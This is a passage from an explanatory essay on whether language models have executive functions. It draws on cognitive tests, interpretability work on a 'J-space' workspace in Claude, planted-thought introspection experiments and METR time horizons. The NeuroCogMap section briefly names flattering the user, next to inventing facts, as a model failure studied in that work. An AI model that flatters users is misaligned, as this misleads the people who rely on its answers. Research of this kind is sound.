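Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give the right answer at least a third of the time. The models did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, 31% to 50% of answers followed the previous rule.

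The same researchers used a flanker task, which tests whether a person can ignore distracting neighbours. The instructions might be to answer A if the middle letter is X or C, and L if it is B or V. In "BBCBB" the right answer is A, but the surrounding letters all correspond to L. People get around 93–96% of such strings right. The models scored only about 40–60%, although they were nearly perfect when the neighbours agreed with the middle letter. The models may have had trouble finding the middle letter rather than ignoring the others, as de Langis and colleagues point out. This is plausible because a model may receive several letters as one token.

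Larger models did no better on either test, but the researchers ran them with compressed weights, which may have hidden some benefit of size. They also excluded reasoning models and chains of thought, arguing that the tests measure automatic thinking because people have to answer them quickly. This seems wrong for card sorting, which neurologists use because it requires deliberate control.

### A wider set of tests

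Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open models from 23 families and compared the results with published human data. In their Stroop test, a label gives the ink colour, and the model has to name it while ignoring the printed word. In the 2-back test, the model receives a series of letters and has to indicate whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. In the go/no-go test, it has to respond to one colour and not to others.

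| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop, correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop, answered with the word itself when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| 2-back, false alarms to ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Go/no-go, responded when they should have held back | 21.4% | 25.4% |

Model size mattered more here than in the card-sorting study. In the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, conflict in the Stroop test reduced accuracy by only about four percentage points more than it did in people, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the nine responded wrongly on no-go trials, though people took the original test under time pressure. On the 2-back test, the large models still made many more false alarms than people did.

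Newer reasoning models change the 2-back result. Only three models were better than people at telling true matches from misleading near-matches, and all three write a chain of thought before answering. They have only 4 to 14 billion weights, so size doesn't explain their success. But the earlier letters stay visible in the prompt, so a model that can write out its working can number them and look two places back. A person with the letters on paper would hardly need working memory either. The result shows that written steps can make up for weak control in direct answers, much as they reduce other habit-like errors.

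Neither study tested the commercial models that most people use in 2026. Park gives examples of ChatGPT-5 failing at executive control and at a Sudoku puzzle as evidence that models lack executive function. But people can fail at Sudoku too, and hand-picked examples don't show how often a model fails.

Scores across tests give some indication of whether one process supplies the control. If it did, models that do well on one control test should tend to do well on the others, beyond what their general ability would predict. Hou and colleagues grouped the tests into traditional categories, such as working memory and cognitive control, and asked whether scores on some tests in a group helped to predict scores on the rest. They found no reliable benefit, and 15% of random groupings predicted at least as well. Most of what the tests had in common was closely related to model size. As the researchers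 say, this doesn't show that models lack executive abilities, but a test named after a human ability may measure something else in a model.

### Planning the end of a line

A good line of verse could come from planning or from luck, so test scores cannot show whether a model plans. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, which then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

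Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the same kind of planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model held "fight" in its middle layers and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The replacement also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", so the planned word affected a word written before it.

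So a model that produces one token at a time can still choose its next token to fit a later one. But the plan covers only a few words, and the planned rhyme may affect the line without any general planner. Gurnee and colleagues used a theory about the brain to look for a more general process.

### Global workspace theory

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors, such as those for vision, speech and movement, that work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. In his theory, a small amount of information at a time enters a global workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. For example, a driver may steer and brake without noticing, but when she sees that the road ahead is closed, she can say so, remember another route, work out how late she will be and decide to phone ahead.

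Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, neurons with long connections broadcast information. A strong enough stimulus sets off "ignition", a sudden spread of sustained activity, about a quarter of a second later. Activity from a weaker stimulus soon dies away. The workspace can hold little at once, so paying attention to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another.

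To look for something similar in a model, Gurnee and colleagues needed a way to find the concepts that it could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's later output:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at a given layer, and h_final is the corresponding list in the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much each number in h_final would change if a number in h changed slightly. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, then converted the results into scores for every token in the vocabulary.

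The averaging separates concepts that the model is generally ready to express from effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts. The average is 2, so the lens associates that direction with "spider". Another direction might raise the score by 6 in the first prompt and lower it by 3 in each of the others. Its average is zero, so the lens does not associate it with "spider".

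J-space is the researchers' name for the set of representations that the lens picks out. It contains at most about 25 active words at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

### Swapping one thought for another

The lens finds concepts that a model can report, so changing them naturally changes what the model reports. More importantly, the model also uses these concepts in its reasoning. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the internal "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

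The model could have been using other representations of the same concept, so the researchers split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside was 10–15% of the total, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from affecting the J-space.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French".

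| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Detected | Detected |

The swap affected the model's answers to questions that required it to report or reason about the language, but not its routine writing in that language. Line breaks followed the same pattern. When a model continues a text, it tracks the line's length without any number appearing in the J-space. When someone asks for the length, the number appears there, and changing it changes the answer. This is fairly close to the distinction psychologists draw between automatic and controlled processing.

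When the researchers applied the same swap to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present. It worked least well on numbers, either because the model calculates with them elsewhere or because the lens doesn't capture them well.

### From a shared workspace to a controller

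A workspace makes the same information available to many processes, while an executive selects which information is shared and which processes should act on it. Evidence that a model broadcasts information therefore doesn't by itself show that anything directs the broadcast.

Some of the experiments, however, concern control. In one, the model had a record of its past choices between A and B and had to repeat the last choice if the outcome had made it "happy" or switch if it had made it "sad". The J-space contained words for the appropriate strategy, such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping these words reversed the choice. In another task, the model needed J-space representations in its earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it. Suppressing the strongest J-space contents altogether left the model fluent, but it struggled with complex reasoning.

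The J-space thus contributes to holding a goal, planning, choosing a strategy and suppressing a response, and disturbing it impairs flexible tasks more than routine ones. This is strong evidence that something in a model does these jobs, but weaker evidence that a single process does them all, because many separate circuits could read from and write to the J-space. A useful next experiment would be to suppress the J-space while a model sorts cards and does the Stroop test, to see whether errors on the two tasks rise together.

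*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect several processes. The researchers sorted the internal features of small open models into 270 groups with similar activity. Suppressing the groups linked to an ability reduced performance on it more than suppressing unrelated groups did. Failures such as inventing facts and flattering the user involved different patterns of disruption. The resulting map looks more like a collection of partly specialised components than a system run by one top-level process.

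### What the researchers do not claim

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they don't claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating in loops. They describe the lens as approximate, and in its basic form it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

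Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list similar differences. At first, it was unclear whether concepts enter the J-space suddenly, as ignition requires. In later analyses, early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while later ones settled on one interpretation. The J-space's capacity of 25 words also seemed too large compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. But many of those words were facets of the same idea, and the J-space held only about six separate ideas at any moment across all layers. The model also performed somewhat worse when it held a concept in mind during arithmetic, as expected if the workspace is limited.

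The lack of loops may matter less than it seems, because successive layers can carry out successive steps and each token the model writes becomes input for the next. But a model does nothing without input or an instruction to write, whereas a resting brain stays active.

This commentary is informed but not wholly independent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, invited it for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the paper changed partly in response to the two neuroscientists' questions. Most of the published evidence also comes from Anthropic's models. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is encouraging but far short of repeating the main experiments.

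### Monitoring and steering internal states

People can deliberately keep something in mind while doing something else. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could also change its internal state on request. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" was the top J-space word in several layers, although the output didn't mention fruit. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers.

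Claude was less good at keeping a thought out. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept much less present than telling it to think about the concept, but more present than giving no instruction. The wording "don't think about" worked worse than "ignore". People who try not to think of a white bear have the same difficulty. When Claude failed to suppress a forbidden thought, the word "damn" sometimes appeared in its J-space. Such signs of self-monitoring came from the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained model already had a workspace but showed few of these signs.

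Another experiment tested whether Claude could report a thought that researchers had planted. The researchers told Claude that a thought might have been inserted, added the internal representation of "lightning" while it read the message, and asked what it had detected. Claude named the planted concept in most trials, and the word did not appear in the rest of its answer. However, the researchers had written the opening of the answer, which said that Claude had detected something. The result shows that Claude can name what is in its workspace, but not that it notices an intrusion unprompted. In a harder test that Jack Lindsey reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had to both notice and name the thought, and it succeeded only about a fifth of the time.

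Monitoring is useful only if it affects what the model does next. Hou and colleagues had models classify strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 made the same bet every time. Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights was right 86.7% of the time but always bet one sweet. The fixed bets mostly reflected a preference for a particular label, since many models kept choosing the same letter when the researchers swapped which bet each letter stood for. Probabilities inside the models separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's stated confidence does. At least some of these models therefore had a usable signal of their own accuracy that did not affect their bets.

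### Consistent pieces without a map

*Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a different account of what models lack. It compares a model's knowledge to a bag of small photographs of a world map. A person would put the photographs together, notice if some did not fit, and perhaps see that South America and Africa look as if they were once joined. The essay suggests that a model can connect three or four photographs to answer a question but never assembles the map. As an example, it describes mathematical proofs in which models define a symbol one way and later use it in another.

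The chess-ranking experiment fits this account quite well because most of the people, unlike the models, combined the separate comparisons into a whole ranking. But about a third of the people, like the models, relied more on separate comparisons. This supports the most common reply to the essay, that people often fail to connect what they know. One reader, for example, had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before realising that two of his assumptions about food and industry contradicted each other.

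Another reply questions the comparison because users constantly restart conversations with models, and a person who debated the same topic a hundred times with no memory of the earlier debates would look shallow too. A further reply suggests keeping a list of definitions that the model may add to but not change, and checking each new step against it. If that fixed the proofs, the problem would be in managing the work rather than in understanding it. The essay concedes that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces. OpenAI's manuscripts with Lean proofs are further evidence of this, because Lean rejects a proof that uses a symbol inconsistently.

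One of the replies proposes that models lack metacognitive skills, which are skills for managing thought. People learn to track their progress on a problem, recall their provisional conclusions before changing topic, and compare new ideas with what they already believe. With practice these become habits, so people rarely notice them or write them down, and a model learns much less about them from text than about grammar or facts. This would explain uneven performance, since a model could have the knowledge to solve a hard problem and still fail to check an easy step.

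A 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues supports part of this argument. They compared the written reasoning of 18 models with people thinking aloud about the same problems. People reflected more on their own approach than the models did. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when a wider one would have helped, and they often rechecked points they had already verified. Guidance on how to organise the reasoning helped some models but made others worse almost as often.

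The argument is plausible but hard to test, because almost any mistake by a capable system could count as a failure to manage its thinking. People who know they should think aloud may also reflect more than usual. Another reader proposed a fairer test of the map comparison, in which a model would have to rebuild two proofs that use the same symbols after their sentences had been mixed together. If models improved at this no faster than at other tasks of similar length, that would support the essay's account.

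### Tasks that take hours

A long task requires all the executive functions at once, and noticing errors matters more as the number of steps grows. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the task if uncorrected, the task succeeds 37% of the time without correction. If the system catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, success rises to 90%. A system that regularly completes long tasks must therefore either make very few mistakes or correct many of them.

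METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

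That figure is a lower bound, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it is dependable, since it fails half of the tasks at its horizon. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear goal that a program can score, so they leave out much of the difficulty of deciding what to do. Even so, a model that could not hold a goal or recover from a mistake would be unlikely to succeed at half of them.

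Results from real research work are less impressive. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. An intervention could range from granting permission to pointing out that the whole approach was wrong. Having to correct the approach would be much stronger evidence about the model's control of the work than having to grant permission. METR counts what a model achieves without such help, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

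### Control from the surrounding software

Products that carry out long tasks usually combine a model with other software. This software may repeat the goal in every prompt, keep a list of unfinished steps, run tests on the result, have the model try again when a test fails, and stop it after a certain time. Software of this kind did nearly all of the coordination in the system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

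Control depends on what manages the list of steps, not on where the list is stored. A model has learned some control if it creates the list itself, consults it at the right moment and changes it when a step fails. If a program always creates the list and inserts it into the prompt, the program is in control.

Researchers can see what different models contribute by running them with the same simple software. To see what the software adds, they can run one model with different software, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

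METR generally runs models in fairly simple software, so its time horizons mostly reflect what the models contribute. Those horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, which is too large an increase for the software to explain, so the models have probably learned much of the control that METR's tasks require. In OpenAI's research tasks, people still choose the priorities and often step in. A record of what they did each time would be better evidence of the control the models still lack than the success rate is.
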